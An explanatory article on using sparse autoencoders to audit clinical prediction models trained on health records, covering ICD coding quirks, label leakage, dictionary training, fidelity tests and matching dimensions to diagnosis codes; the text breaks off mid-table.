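# Auditing clinical prediction models on health records with sparse autoencoder concepts

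## Clinical prediction models, diagnosis codes and sparse autoencoders

A clinical prediction model turns a patient's record into a probability of an outcome, such as death in hospital or readmission within 30 days. The record is usually an electronic health record (EHR), the dated file of a patient's diagnoses, tests, drugs, procedures and notes. When a model gives a patient a high risk of death, an auditor may have to find out whether the score depends on the patient's disease or on an accident of how the hospital keeps its records. One recent method is to attach a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to the model, a small second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a short list of active dimensions. The auditor tries to interpret each dimension clinically and then to check whether the risk score depends on it.

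A model can predict death extremely well because of how hospitals keep records, so an auditor needs to check more than its accuracy. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained three ordinary classifiers using only the diagnosis codes of hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified records from one American hospital. On later admissions, the classifiers reached an AUROC between 0.971 and 0.976, better than published models that used far more of the record. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing.) But the codes with the most weight included brain death, cardiac arrest and an encounter for palliative care. Hospitals finalise these codes only after discharge, so most of that information would not yet exist while the patient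 was being treated.

### From a record to a risk score

The models discussed here take in data as tokens, which are units such as a diagnosis code, a laboratory value sorted into a bin, or a piece of a word. The model assigns each token a vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds some information from the patient's other tokens to each token's vector. A hidden state is the vector for one token or one patient at a given layer. After a few layers, the hidden state for acid reflux can differ between a patient who also has gastritis and one who does not.

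To predict a patient's risk, the model pools the token vectors into a single vector, for instance by averaging them, and computes a score *s* from it. In the simplest case, *s* is a weighted sum of the vector's numbers plus a constant. The risk is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), so a score of −2 gives a risk of 12% and a score of −1 gives 27%.

The simplest kind of health record is a list of diagnoses. In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on 5.1 million diagnoses from 502,383 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort. Each diagnosis is one token, entered once at its first recorded date. Other tokens mark birth, death, and the start and end of the sequence. The median participant has only eight events. The model learned to predict masked diagnoses, so it does not produce a risk score itself. Antal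 and colleagues instead fitted separate logistic regressions on summaries of its hidden states to identify patients whose prescriptions suggested treatment-resistant depression. An auditor of such a system has to distinguish the model that builds the hidden states from the one that turns them into a score.

Models of hospital stays need more than diagnosis codes. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) audited one such model, FlatASCEND, in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*. Each of its tokens combines the kind of event, its name and a rough size in one label. For example, LAB:TROPONIN_T:Q5 stands for a high result on a laboratory test for troponin T, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, but doesn't record the exact value. The model handles time separately. The companion paper on the model, *FlatASCEND* (2026), fits the gaps between events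 with a distribution that has a spike at zero, because about half of all events occur at the same time as another event in the same encounter.

Intensive care records are streams of measurements. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) represents each event as a time, a variable and a value, and uses roughly the first 48 hours of a stay. The data cover 135 variables in the older MIMIC-III database and 132 in MIMIC-IV, and about 14% of patients died in hospital. The audited models differ in how they handle the value. Some pass the raw number through a small network to get one token per event, others sort it into bins, and one works on a grid of times by variables. In every design, the input includes only the measurements that staff took, so the pattern of testing reflects what staff suspected as well as the patient's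 physiology.

In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) use 49,832 discharge notes, about 1,830 of them from patients who died, to predict death within 30 days of discharge. Their two language models accept at most 512 and 4,096 tokens, and many notes are longer. They therefore cut each note into overlapping chunks, average the token vectors within each chunk, combine the chunks with learned weights, and compute the score with a final weighted sum. They worry that a model can pick up on recording artefacts such as templates, separators and repeated boilerplate, which come from how people entered or processed the data and not from the patient's condition.

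De-identification can add placeholders that a model can use to tell one hospital from another. In MIMIC-III, for example, a string such as "Hospital1 18" replaces the name of a particular hospital. *Towards unstructured mortality prediction with free-text clinical notes* (2019) describes a cleaning step that collapses all such placeholders into one token, which removes this distinction.

### What a diagnosis code records

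Auditors mostly use diagnosis codes to assign meanings to dimensions, so the value of an audit depends on what a code represents. The standard list is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), maintained by the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's *International statistical classification of diseases and related health problems* (2016), the manual for the tenth revision, describes a hierarchy of 22 chapters, which are divided into blocks and then into three-character categories, most of which are subdivided by a fourth character. For example, K21 is reflux disease, in the block for the oesophagus, stomach and duodenum within the chapter on the digestive system, and K21.0 is reflux disease with inflammation of the oesophagus. Codes in the American version, ICD-10-CM, have up to seven characters.

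A category may hold a single disease or a group of loosely related ones, and there is usually a place for "other" and "unspecified" conditions. The ICD exists for counting and is, according to its manual, "neither intended nor suitable for indexing of distinct clinical entities". Antal and colleagues use only the first three characters of each code, so their model represents K21.0 and the rest of K21 with the same token.

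Trained coders usually assign diagnosis codes from what clinicians have written, according to *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding*, a systematic review. The codes are used for record management, reimbursement, health planning and research. In the United States, coders follow the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) from two federal health agencies, CMS and NCHS. Under these rules, coders assign a code based on the provider's statement that the patient has the condition, whatever clinical criteria the provider used. Two doctors with different thresholds for diagnosing sepsis can therefore produce different codes for similar patients.

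Patients who have a condition may not have the diagnosis code for it. Chuen, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Accuracy of International Classification of Diseases (ICD) Coding for Delirium*, reviewed the charts of older patients at three Toronto hospitals and found 108 with delirium, an acute disturbance of attention and awareness. Only 50 of them (46.3%) had the delirium code, F05, as did three of the 758 patients without delirium. Among the patients with delirium, 67.2% got the code when their discharge summary contained the word "delirium", compared with 12.2% when it did not. The true capture rate is probably even lower, since the chart review misses some cases. F05 is therefore good evidence of delirium, but its absence is very weak evidence against it. If a dimension fires on delirious patients whether or not they have the code, a comparison with F05 will understate its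 accuracy.

Codes can also be wrong, or correct only by convention. For blood clots in the lung, *Limitations of pulmonary embolism ICD-10 codes in emergency department administrative data* attributes the largest share of coding errors to ambiguous physician notes. Under the CMS and NCHS guidelines, coders record two conditions as related if the classification joins them by the word "with", even if no doctor linked them, unless the notes clearly state otherwise or another guideline requires an explicit link. Outpatient coders may not code a diagnosis that the doctor calls "probable" or "suspected" and must code the symptom instead, while hospitals follow a different practice for inpatients. The same suspected disease can therefore be recorded as a disease for an inpatient but as a cough for an outpatient. A model that learns this difference has learned a real pattern in the data, but the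 pattern comes from coding rules rather than from the patients' lungs.

An admission's diagnosis codes can also reveal events that happened after the time of prediction. Ramadan and colleagues give the example of a patient who arrives with unspecified abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest. On the first day only the pain is known, but the finished record lists everything. Of the 100 prediction studies on the MIMIC databases that they reviewed, 92 predicted something within the same admission, and 37 of those 92 (40.2%) used that admission's codes as inputs. "Present on admission" flags don't solve the problem, because coders add them after they have settled the codes. Codes from earlier stays are safer, at least for chronic conditions like diabetes.

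Like diagnosis codes, comfort-care orders and the last laboratory results before death reveal the outcome. Sainsbury and colleagues predicted death in MIMIC-IV from averaged hidden states, with an AUROC of 0.975 using the whole stay and 0.914 using only the first 48 hours.

*Machine-Learned Codes from EHR Data Predict Hard Outcomes* (Yin, Shao et al., 2025) used a model to estimate the probability of each of 200 blocks of ICD codes for 894,154 outpatient visits by American veterans. The estimates predicted death or rehospitalisation better than the codes people had assigned, and on review the estimated ICD chapters were also more accurate. If that holds for other models, a dimension that disagrees with the codes may sometimes describe the patient more accurately than the codes do, but an auditor cannot tell from the disagreement alone whether it does.

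### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state

Reading the hidden state directly, one coordinate at a time, tends to fail because a model has far more to represent than it has coordinates. The UK Biobank model of Antal and colleagues has 256 coordinates and 1,133 different tokens, and it must also keep track of dates and of which diagnoses occur together. Training does not reward it for giving any of these its own coordinate. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026), a review of the method in medicine, describes the result, known as superposition, in which a concept such as heart failure spreads over many coordinates and each coordinate takes part in many concepts.

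Single coordinates can still be interpretable, however. Antal and colleagues kept only coordinates above a threshold and looked for simple rules, such as "the code is K21", that predict when each one is active. The median score was 0.751 for these coordinates and 0.699 for the dimensions of their SAE, where 1 is perfect prediction. But the coordinates would give an auditor a poor account of the hidden states, because they left 81% of the variation unexplained, compared with 0.2% for the SAE.

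An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a hidden state *h* and computes an activation *z* for each dimension, a number for how strongly that dimension fires. It sets weak and negative values to zero, so that on any one token most dimensions are silent. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state as a weighted sum:

*ĥ* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *d*₁ is the decoder direction of the first dimension, the vector that it adds per unit of activation, and *b* is a constant vector. The full set of dimensions is the dictionary, and it is usually much larger than the number of coordinates in *h*. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss small over many hidden states, while the clinical model itself stays frozen:

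loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by α. Some designs replace the penalty with a hard rule, such as keeping only the 16 largest activations. The four audits described so far used quite different sizes.

| Audit | Records | Dimensions in the dictionary | Active at once |
|---|---|---|---|
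| Antal and colleagues | Diagnosis histories | 4,096 per layer | 15 to 21 per token, on average |
| Sainsbury and colleagues | Coded hospital and outpatient events | 3,072 per layer | 16 per token |
| Yeo and colleagues | Intensive-care measurements | 1,280 | 128 time windows per stay |
| Mu and Chen | Discharge notes | 8,192 | 64 per token |

Neither term of the loss uses diagnoses, outcomes or the risk score. The SAE learns only to reconstruct hidden states from a few active dimensions, so the auditor must gather evidence afterwards to establish what, if anything, its dimensions mean clinically.

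The SAE takes the model's hidden states as its input, whereas an older use of sparse autoencoders in this field takes the patient data directly. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2020), in *The application of unsupervised deep learning in predictive models*, trained sparse autoencoders on hospital variables, compressing 469 predictors into 200 new ones to predict readmission. An autoencoder trained this way summarises patients' records but doesn't show how another model uses them.

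A small example shows what sparsity does and does not settle. Take a hidden state with two coordinates and a dictionary with three decoder directions:

- *d*₁ = (1, 0), which we may imagine as kidney failure
- *d*₂ = (0, 1), heart failure
- *d*₃ = (0.6, 0.8), a joint pattern of the two

Let the constant *b* be zero. The hidden state (1.2, 1.6) equals both 2*d*₃ and 1.2*d*₁ + 1.6*d*₂, so either description gives zero reconstruction error. The first has a lower sparsity penalty because it uses one dimension with a total activation of 2, while the second uses two dimensions with a total of 2.8. A mixture such as *d*₃ + 0.6*d*₁ + 0.8*d*₂ also gives the same vector, with a total of 2.4. The first coordinate alone cannot distinguish kidney failure at strength 1.2 from the joint pattern at strength 2, because it is 1.2 in both cases.

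Clinically, one description contains a single cardiorenal pattern and the other contains two separate failing organs. But the later layers of the model receive only the vector (1.2, 1.6), which doesn't identify either description as the model's own. The sparsity penalty favours the shorter description. Brevity is a reasonable guide, but it doesn't establish that a description is clinically correct. The penalty's preference also depends on scale. If *d*₃ had been (0.3, 0.4), it would have needed an activation of 4, and the penalty would have favoured the two-organ description. This is one reason to keep all decoder directions the same length.

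The penalty also slightly shrinks the activations it selects. With α at 0.2, the loss in this example is smallest when *d*₃ has an activation of 1.9 rather than 2, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the added reconstruction error. A hard limit on the number of active dimensions avoids this shrinkage, which is part of its appeal.

### What an audit may claim

An auditor with a trained SAE can make claims of very different strength about the model:

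1. The model's hidden state contains a pattern: some dimension fires on certain tokens or patients and stays silent on others.
2. The pattern matches a diagnosis code, or a group of codes.
3. The risk score depends on the pattern, so that the score would change if the pattern were absent.
4. That dependence is clinically wrong.

Each claim needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it. Antal and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions, treating recoverable information, an interpretable description and a demonstrated role in the computation as separate targets of evaluation. A dimension should be called a concept only when evidence supports a clinical interpretation of it, and that evidence may not show whether the score depends on the dimension.

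For one dimension in their UK Biobank model, the first claim holds but the second fails, at least for diseases. Self-reported diagnoses account for 98.6% of its total activation, which is strongly concentrated on 1 July, apparently a placeholder for unknown diagnosis dates. When Antal and colleagues moved such events to 15 June, the dimension stopped activating, which supports the first claim. The second fails because the dimension tracks a date and a data source. The edit didn't test the third claim, that a risk score depends on the dimension, because it measured only activation. If that claim is true, the dimension is the kind of recording artefact an auditor hopes to catch, and an audit that discarded every dimension without a matching code would miss it.

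The fourth claim is the hardest to support. In one of the classifiers that Ramadan and colleagues trained on codes alone, the 17th most important code for predicting death was a superficial injury to the cornea. They suggest that the code signals low risk because staff who take the trouble to record a scratched eye are probably looking after a stable patient. Their importance measure shows how much a code helps the classifier separate patients, but not whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk. The result therefore establishes that the classifier depends on the code, while their explanation is plausible but still a guess.

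The SAE also can't determine whether a model's reliance on a code is an error. Metzger and colleagues regard these networks as tools for auditing a model after training, not for clinical validation. As the palliative-care code shows, someone has to know when the hospital enters the code and what the model is for. Relying on a code entered after discharge is an error in an alarm meant for the second day of a stay, but it may be acceptable in a program that sorts closed records for research.

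## Training the dictionary and checking that it preserves the model

An SAE learns from hidden states at one layer of the clinical model, so an auditor has to pick a layer before training. Because each layer mixes in more of the patient's record, later layers can have clinically richer dimensions, but their hidden states are harder for the SAE to reconstruct.

### Choosing a layer

The effect of depth is easiest to see in FlatASCEND, an eight-layer transformer with 14.5 million parameters that predicts each event in a record from the events before it. Sainsbury and colleagues trained a separate SAE at each of ten points in the model, from the input (layer 0) to the output of the final rescaling step (layer 9). Each SAE maps 384 coordinates to 3,072 dimensions, exactly 16 of which are active on each token. The figures below come from INSPECT, which contains records from about 19,000 outpatients.

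| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions that fire on a single token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Mean number of token types per dimension | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Dimensions confined to one category, such as laboratory tests | 85.3% | 4.4% |
| Share of variance explained | 1.000 | 0.848 |

The layer-0 result is close to guaranteed because the model has not yet mixed information between tokens, and 3,072 dimensions are more than enough to give each of the 220 tokens in the INSPECT vocabulary its own. By layer 6, a dimension can correspond to a clinical situation. For example, one dimension in the MIMIC-IV version fires mostly on benzodiazepines but also on opioids and propofol, a combination typical of sedated patients on ventilators.

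Firing on 30 token types doesn't make a dimension a concept, though. Sixteen dimensions must fire on every token, however simple, so a dimension may fire only weakly on some of those 30 types. Sainsbury and colleagues also found that 92.2% of layer-6 dimensions draw more than half of their activations from one category, which is mildly reassuring, although one of the categories, "laboratory tests", is very broad.

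Variance explained, which measures how closely the SAE rebuilds the hidden states, generally falls with depth. On INSPECT, it falls to a minimum of 0.848 at layer 6, then recovers slightly to 0.860 at layer 9. Sainsbury and colleagues describe the same U-shape for MIMIC-IV, but their figures keep falling, from 0.895 at layer 6 to 0.884 at layer 9. The layer that the SAE rebuilds least accurately therefore differs between the two datasets.

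The UK Biobank transformer, called Delphi-MLM, has only two layers. Antal and colleagues fitted an SAE with 4,096 dimensions to each layer and catalogued the dimensions in an atlas called TRAIL-UKB. Their layer 0 is the output of the first transformer layer, so it already contains some context. For each dimension, they searched for the simple rule that best predicts when it fires. Rules that involve the patient's other diagnoses made up 16.0% of the rules in the first layer and 33.3% in the second. Rules about the source of a record, such as self-report, appeared only in the second layer, so an audit of the first layer alone would have missed them.

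Yeo and colleagues compared layers by replacing the measurements that their method ranked as most important and recording how much the predicted risk changed. For a plain transformer, the last layer worked best, with an average change of 0.149 against 0.105 three layers earlier. For a pretrained transformer with the same architecture, the change was only 0.029 at the last layer but 0.216 three layers earlier. For this model they chose a layer between these two, where the change was 0.091, because the rankings from the highest-scoring layer agreed with a standard severity score hardly better than chance on several tasks. A third model, STraTS, gave poor results at every layer. They attribute this to STraTS averaging each layer's output with its input, which makes the vectors for different measurements more and more alike.

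No single layer is always the right choice. For auditing a risk score, the advantage of the last layer before pooling is that no later layer can mix in other tokens. An earlier layer may have cleaner dimensions, but the rest of the model can still change how those dimensions affect the score.

### Dictionary size and the number of active dimensions

Sainsbury and colleagues varied both quantities at layer 6 on INSPECT. The entries are shares of variance explained.

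| Dimensions in the dictionary | 8 active | 16 active | 32 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 0.669 | 0.842 | 0.932 |
| 3,072 | 0.671 | 0.848 | 0.939 |
| 6,144 | 0.672 | 0.851 | 0.941 |

Quadrupling the dictionary adds less than 0.01 in every column, whereas going from 8 to 32 active dimensions adds about 0.27. This makes sense because each extra active dimension adds another vector to the sum that rebuilds the state, while a bigger dictionary only offers a better choice of vectors. However, more active dimensions also make the description longer. With 32 per token, a 200-token record has 6,400 activations.

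Dictionary size may still matter in ways this table can't show. For example, the larger dictionary might have a separate dimension for a rare disease that the smaller one merges with a common disease, and the average reconstruction error would barely change.

Large dictionaries also contain dimensions that never fire. In the UK Biobank dictionaries, 480 of the 8,192 dimensions had no activations and another 545 had fewer than ten. Yeo and colleagues found that between 1.6% and 24.3% of their 1,280 dimensions went unused in the mortality task, depending on the model and the database. An auditor should report the number of dimensions in use as well as the nominal size.

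### Four sparsity rules

For each dimension *j*, the encoder computes a raw score *u*ⱼ, which is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates plus a constant. A sparsity rule then turns these scores into activations *z*ⱼ.

TopK, the rule in FlatASCEND's SAEs, keeps the *K* largest scores on each token:

*z*ⱼ = *u*ⱼ if *u*ⱼ is among the *K* largest scores, and 0 otherwise

The loss is then the reconstruction error alone. The drawback is that a routine sodium result gets as many active dimensions as a diagnosis of septic shock.

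BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the *B* × *K* largest scores across a batch of *B* tokens. The average is still *K* per token, but a complicated token can have more and a simple one fewer. After training, a fixed cut-off estimated from the training batches replaces the ranking, so that a patient's activations don't depend on which other patients are in the batch.

JumpReLU gives every dimension its own learned threshold θⱼ:

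*z*ⱼ = *u*ⱼ if *u*ⱼ > θⱼ, and 0 otherwise

Antal and colleagues use a rule that leaves scores above the threshold unchanged. This rule doesn't limit how many dimensions can be active, so they add a penalty proportional to the sum of tanh(4*z*ⱼ‖*d*ⱼ‖) over all dimensions, where ‖*d*ⱼ‖ is the length of the decoder direction. For a direction of length 1, an activation of 0.5 adds 0.96 to the sum and an activation of 2 adds 1.00. The penalty therefore approximates a count of active dimensions and does little to shrink strong activations. The factor ‖*d*ⱼ‖ also removes the dependence on scale that a plain penalty has.

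To see how the three rules differ, suppose four dimensions have scores of 5, 4, 3 and 0.4 on token A and 2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on token B.

| Rule | Kept on token A | Kept on token B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, *K* = 2 | 5, 4 | 2, 0.3 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 5, 4, 3 | 2 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 1, 1, 1 and 0.35 | 5, 4, 3, 0.4 | 2 |

TopK drops a score of 3 on one token and keeps a score of 0.3 on token B. Token B will therefore appear in a list of tokens on which the second dimension fires, and someone reading that list may read a meaning into it.

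The fourth variant, Matryoshka, changes the loss and can be combined with any of these rules. It addresses feature splitting, in which a large dictionary replaces one broad dimension, say for liver disease, with many narrow ones. The dimensions have a fixed order, and the SAE has to rebuild the state several times, each time using only the first *m* of them:

loss = average over *m* of ‖*h* − *b* − (*z*₁*d*₁ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ)‖²

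Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, set *m* to 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192. The first 128 dimensions are used in all four reconstructions, so they tend to learn broad patterns, while later dimensions learn finer distinctions. They combined this with TopK and chose *K* = 40 after trying values from 5 to 80.

It is hard to say which rule is best for health records. Antal and colleagues compared their SAE with another learned dictionary that keeps only the largest activations, and their SAE left 0.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 7.5% for the alternative. But their SAE averaged 18.3 active dimensions per token while the alternative had 14, and the FlatASCEND sweep shows how much such a difference can matter.

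### Which hidden states to train on

Antal and colleagues trained the SAEs on hidden states from unaltered histories, although the UK Biobank transformer had learned from masked ones. They used only participants from the training portion of the cohort and held out others for evaluation. They trained each SAE on 200 million tokens, or about 40 passes over the same data at roughly 13 tokens per participant.

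FlatASCEND's SAEs had much less training, with 10,000 steps of 16 patients each, or 160,000 patient records in all. That is enough for several passes over INSPECT but covers at most 38% of MIMIC-IV's 425,000 admissions. For a third database, eICU, Sainsbury and colleagues left the MIMIC-IV model unchanged and fitted a new SAE to its hidden states on eICU patients. An auditor can do the same at a hospital that has bought a model from elsewhere, if the vendor gives access to the hidden states.

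Training can erase dimensions that represent rare patterns. In FlatASCEND's SAEs, a dimension that stays inactive for 1,000 steps, or 16,000 patients, gets new weights chosen to suit the inputs that the SAE currently reconstructs worst. A pattern found in one patient in 50,000 would be absent from about 73% of such stretches, so a dimension that represents it would probably be overwritten. Antal and colleagues use a gentler method, an extra loss term that pushes the scores of inactive dimensions up towards their thresholds.

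The records should also end where the model's input will end in practice. In FlatASCEND, the cutoff doesn't change any single hidden state, because each token's state depends only on earlier events. The UK Biobank model processes histories in both directions, so a diagnosis from 2015 can change the hidden state of one from 2005. An SAE trained on complete histories from such a model and then applied to records cut off at the time of prediction would have to reconstruct hidden states unlike those it was trained on.

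### Encoding tokens or whole patients

All the SAEs described so far, except those in *Glyph*, encode each token or measurement. Holland and colleagues start from a single vector for each CT scan, radiology report or laboratory history. They look for markers of future disease in general-purpose models rather than auditing a risk score, but an auditor could treat a model's pooled patient vector in the same way.

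The two approaches don't give the same result. Suppose one token in a ten-token record has a strength of 3 along some decoder direction, the other nine have none, and the SAE sets anything below 0.5 to zero. If the auditor encodes the tokens first, the dimension activates at 3 on that one token and averages 0.3 across the record. If the auditor averages the hidden states first, the pooled vector has a strength of only 0.3 along that direction, so the dimension doesn't activate. Averaging first can therefore miss a brief but important event.

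Encoding tokens also shows where in the record a dimension fired, and the auditor can still summarize each patient. The decoder only adds vectors together, so averaging the activations and then decoding gives the same vector as decoding every token and then averaging. Antal and colleagues rely on this property but point out that it fails if the auditor takes the maximum over tokens, or if the SAE rescales each token's state and the auditor restores the original lengths only after averaging.

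Pooling first makes review far easier, because each patient has 40 active dimensions rather than thousands, and many risk models compute the score from a pooled vector anyway. But it leaves far fewer examples to learn from. Holland and colleagues trained on 15,331 CT studies, with a dictionary of 8,192 dimensions for each type of data. They obtained 3,315 features from the reports, 627 from the laboratory histories and only 343 from the scans.

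### Dimensions with a time window and a set of variables

Intensive care poses a problem for both approaches. Respiratory failure may develop over ten hours and show up in oxygen saturation, ventilator settings and blood gases, so no single measurement captures it, and a pooled vector doesn't preserve when it happened. Yeo and colleagues built their Temporal Island SAE for such patterns. Each dimension has a fixed set of variables and, for each patient, up to four time windows, called "islands". The SAE works in five steps.

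1. **Build a grid.** The frozen clinical model produces a vector for each measurement. The SAE places each vector in a grid with 48 time steps, one per hour, and a column for each variable. It marks cells without a measurement as empty, and it subtracts the average vector for each variable.
2. **Compute a trace for each dimension.** Each dimension *k* has non-negative weights *W* on at most five variables, and a vector *e*ₖ that picks out one direction in the hidden state. Its trace at hour *t* is *A*ₖ(*t*) = max(0, Σᵥ *W*ₖᵥ (*h*ₜᵥ · *e*ₖ) + *b*ₖ), where the sum runs over variables with a measurement in that hour.
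3. **Place the windows.** A small network reads the trace and proposes four centres μ. The width σ of each window follows from how the trace spreads around its centre, within limits of 0.5 and 12 hours. The window is a bell curve, *g*(*t*) = exp(−(*t* − μ)²/2σ²). With a centre at hour 20 and a width of 4, its value is 1 at hour 20, 0.61 at hour 24 and 0.14 at hour 28.
4. **Keep the strongest windows.** The 1,280 dimensions have 5,120 candidate windows between them. The SAE scores each one by the total activation inside it, divided by the square root of its effective length so that wide windows don't win automatically, and multiplied by a learned factor between 0 and 1. It keeps 128 per patient and fades out each trace outside its surviving windows.
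5. **Rebuild the grid.** Each dimension adds its decoder direction to the cells of at most three variables, in proportion to its trace and to the variable's weight. The SAE then adds the averages back.

Training minimises the reconstruction error in the cells that contain measurements, relative to each vector's size. Other loss terms keep each dimension's windows apart, discourage long windows and make different dimensions use different variables. Another term rewards dimensions whose variables belong to a single clinical system, such as the kidneys or the circulation.

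This last term affects what an auditor can conclude. Yeo and colleagues report that 91.9% of the dictionary is coherent by clinical system, falling to 36.9% when they remove the time windows and the grouping by system. Much of the coherence therefore comes from the design of the SAE, and it is weak evidence that the clinical model organises patients by organ. Removing the windows and grouping hardly affected how well the method identified measurements that change the prediction, but lifting the limit on variables reduced that performance by 58% to 75%.

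### Two tests of fidelity

Before interpreting any dimension, an auditor should check that the rebuilt states can stand in for the originals. The simplest measure is the share of variance explained:

1 − Σ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / Σ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average hidden state, and both sums run over all evaluation tokens. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always returned the average would score 0. The UK Biobank SAEs explain 99.9% of the variance in the first layer and 99.7% in the second.

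Yeo and colleagues instead report the cosine similarity between original and rebuilt states, which ranges from 0.83 to 0.91 across their five models. The reconstruction errors are larger than these values suggest. For a single vector, a cosine of 0.91 means that the rebuilt version misses at least 17% of the original's squared length, and 0.83 means at least 31%.

Neither measure involves the model's output, so the second test checks whether using the rebuilt hidden states changes the model's predictions. The auditor runs the model up to the chosen layer, replaces every hidden state with its rebuilt version, runs the remaining layers, and compares the predictions with the original ones. When Antal and colleagues did this on 100,000 token positions, the model's top prediction stayed the same at 98.6% of positions for the first layer and 98.1% for the second.

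The test behind this strong result may have been easy, because the model can often "predict" a diagnosis in a complete history by copying it from the input. An earlier version with the same architecture chose the right code 96.7% of the time when the code was left in place, but only 17.5% when it was masked. If the replacement test used complete histories, as the SAE training did, high agreement mostly means that the rebuilt state still identifies its own token. In addition, more than a fifth of positions are markers for birth or for the start and end of the sequence, which are presumably easy to rebuild.

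Antal and colleagues also compared the predicted distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the sum of *P* log(*P*/*Q*) over all possible tokens, where *P* is a token's original probability and *Q* is its probability after replacement. The divergence averaged 0.007 for the first layer and 0.021 for the second. Raising the probability of one diagnosis from 5% to 10% and shrinking the others in proportion gives a divergence of 0.017. An average of 0.021 could mean a moderate change in every patient, or trivial changes in most and large ones in a few.

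In FlatASCEND, the SAE misses 10% to 15% of the variance at layer 6. Sainsbury and colleagues wanted to measure how removing a few dimensions alters a simulated drug effect, but running the model on the SAE's reconstructions of its states added noise of about ±0.43 to the odds ratio, enough to hide the effect of a single dimension.

### How a good average can hide a lost signal

A dictionary can explain nearly all the variance in the hidden state and still lose information that determines a patient's risk score. Variance explained weights each direction by how much patients differ along it, while the risk score uses different weights. If the score *s* is a weighted sum of the hidden state *h* with weights *w*, replacing *h* with its reconstruction *ĥ* changes *s* by *w* · (*ĥ* − *h*), so a small error along *w* can change the score more than a large error in another direction.

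Suppose that the hidden states have a total variance of 100, and that a rare disease, present in one patient in 1,000, shifts the state by 5 units along a direction of its own. This shift contributes 0.001 × 0.999 × 25, or about 0.025, to the variance. An SAE that left out this shift but rebuilt everything else perfectly would still explain 99.97% of the variance. If the risk score has a weight of 0.6 on that direction, it falls by 3 for a patient with the disease when the auditor swaps in the rebuilt state. For a patient whose score was −1 before the swap, the predicted risk drops from 27% to under 2%.

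The replacement test can also miss this if its result is only an average. Errors on one patient in 1,000 can lower the agreement rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the best UK Biobank result still has disagreement at 1.4% of positions. Antal and colleagues pool common and rare diagnoses in their fidelity figures, so it is unclear whether the disagreements fall mainly on rare ones.

AUROC is also a coarse measure. In the FlatASCEND sweep with 3,072 dimensions, increasing the active dimensions from 8 to 32 raised variance explained from 0.671 to 0.939, but the AUROC for predicting death from the activations rose only from 0.916 to 0.938.

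An audit should therefore report how replacement changes each patient's risk score. The typical change is useful, but the largest 1% of changes and the number of patients who cross the alert threshold are more informative. The auditor should report these figures separately for patients who had the outcome and for patients with uncommon diagnoses. It also helps to repeat the test with every hidden state replaced by the average hidden state. When few patients die, even this replacement may preserve most of the model's yes-or-no predictions, which would show that a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that the dictionary preserves the model.

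If the score is a weighted sum, the auditor can also compute *w* · (*h* − *ĥ*), the part of each patient's score that the dictionary doesn't explain, and list it next to the contributions of the dimensions. If this remainder is large for some group of patients, allowing more active dimensions or adding training records from that group may reduce it. Good results are less certain for small groups. If none of 50 patients with a rare disease shows a large change, the true rate of large changes in this group could still be about 6%.

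## Matching dimensions to diagnosis codes

A dictionary that preserves the model's predictions is still only a numbered list of dimensions. To find out what one of them tracks, an auditor usually compares the patients on whom it fires with the patients who have each diagnosis code. The comparison takes six steps:

1. Reduce each dimension's activations to one number per patient or per visit, such as the maximum over all tokens.
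2. Choose a firing threshold, and count the dimension as on or off for each patient.
3. For each code, count the patients with and without the code on whom the dimension fires, and those on whom it stays silent.
4. Turn these four counts into measures of association.
5. Tighten the significance level to allow for the number of dimension–code pairs.
6. Recompute the measures for the surviving pairs on patients who played no part in the earlier steps.

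Taking the maximum in step 1 suits brief events. Duan, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *CADENCE*, trained an SAE on a model that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). They kept each dimension's maximum over a recording because many abnormalities, such as a premature beat, last only a moment and an average would dilute them. In health records, however, the maximum is biased towards long stays. If a dimension misfires on one token in 1,000, it will fire at least once in 2% of records with 20 tokens and in 86% of records with 2,000. It will then seem to match any code that is common among patients with long stays. Comparing patients whose records have similar lengths would expose this.

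The auditor also has to decide whether a code applies to a single visit or to the patient across visits. A diabetes code from one visit reasonably applies to later visits. A pneumonia code should be compared only with activations from the same visit. Otherwise, if the patient returns with a broken hip, a dimension that detects pneumonia and is correctly inactive will be scored as a miss.

The simplest threshold counts every positive activation as firing, but it works badly with a TopK rule, which forces some weak activations on every token. Duan and colleagues avoid the threshold by computing an AUROC directly from the activations. They also fold it, so that 0.3 becomes 0.7 and a dimension that fires less in patients with a disease counts as much as one that fires more. This is a fair test of what the hidden state contains, but "atrial fibrillation concept" would be a poor label for a dimension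 that fires on everybody except patients with atrial fibrillation.

### One dimension and one code

Suppose an auditor checks one dimension against N18, the code for chronic kidney disease, in 10,000 patients.

| | Has N18 | No N18 | Total |
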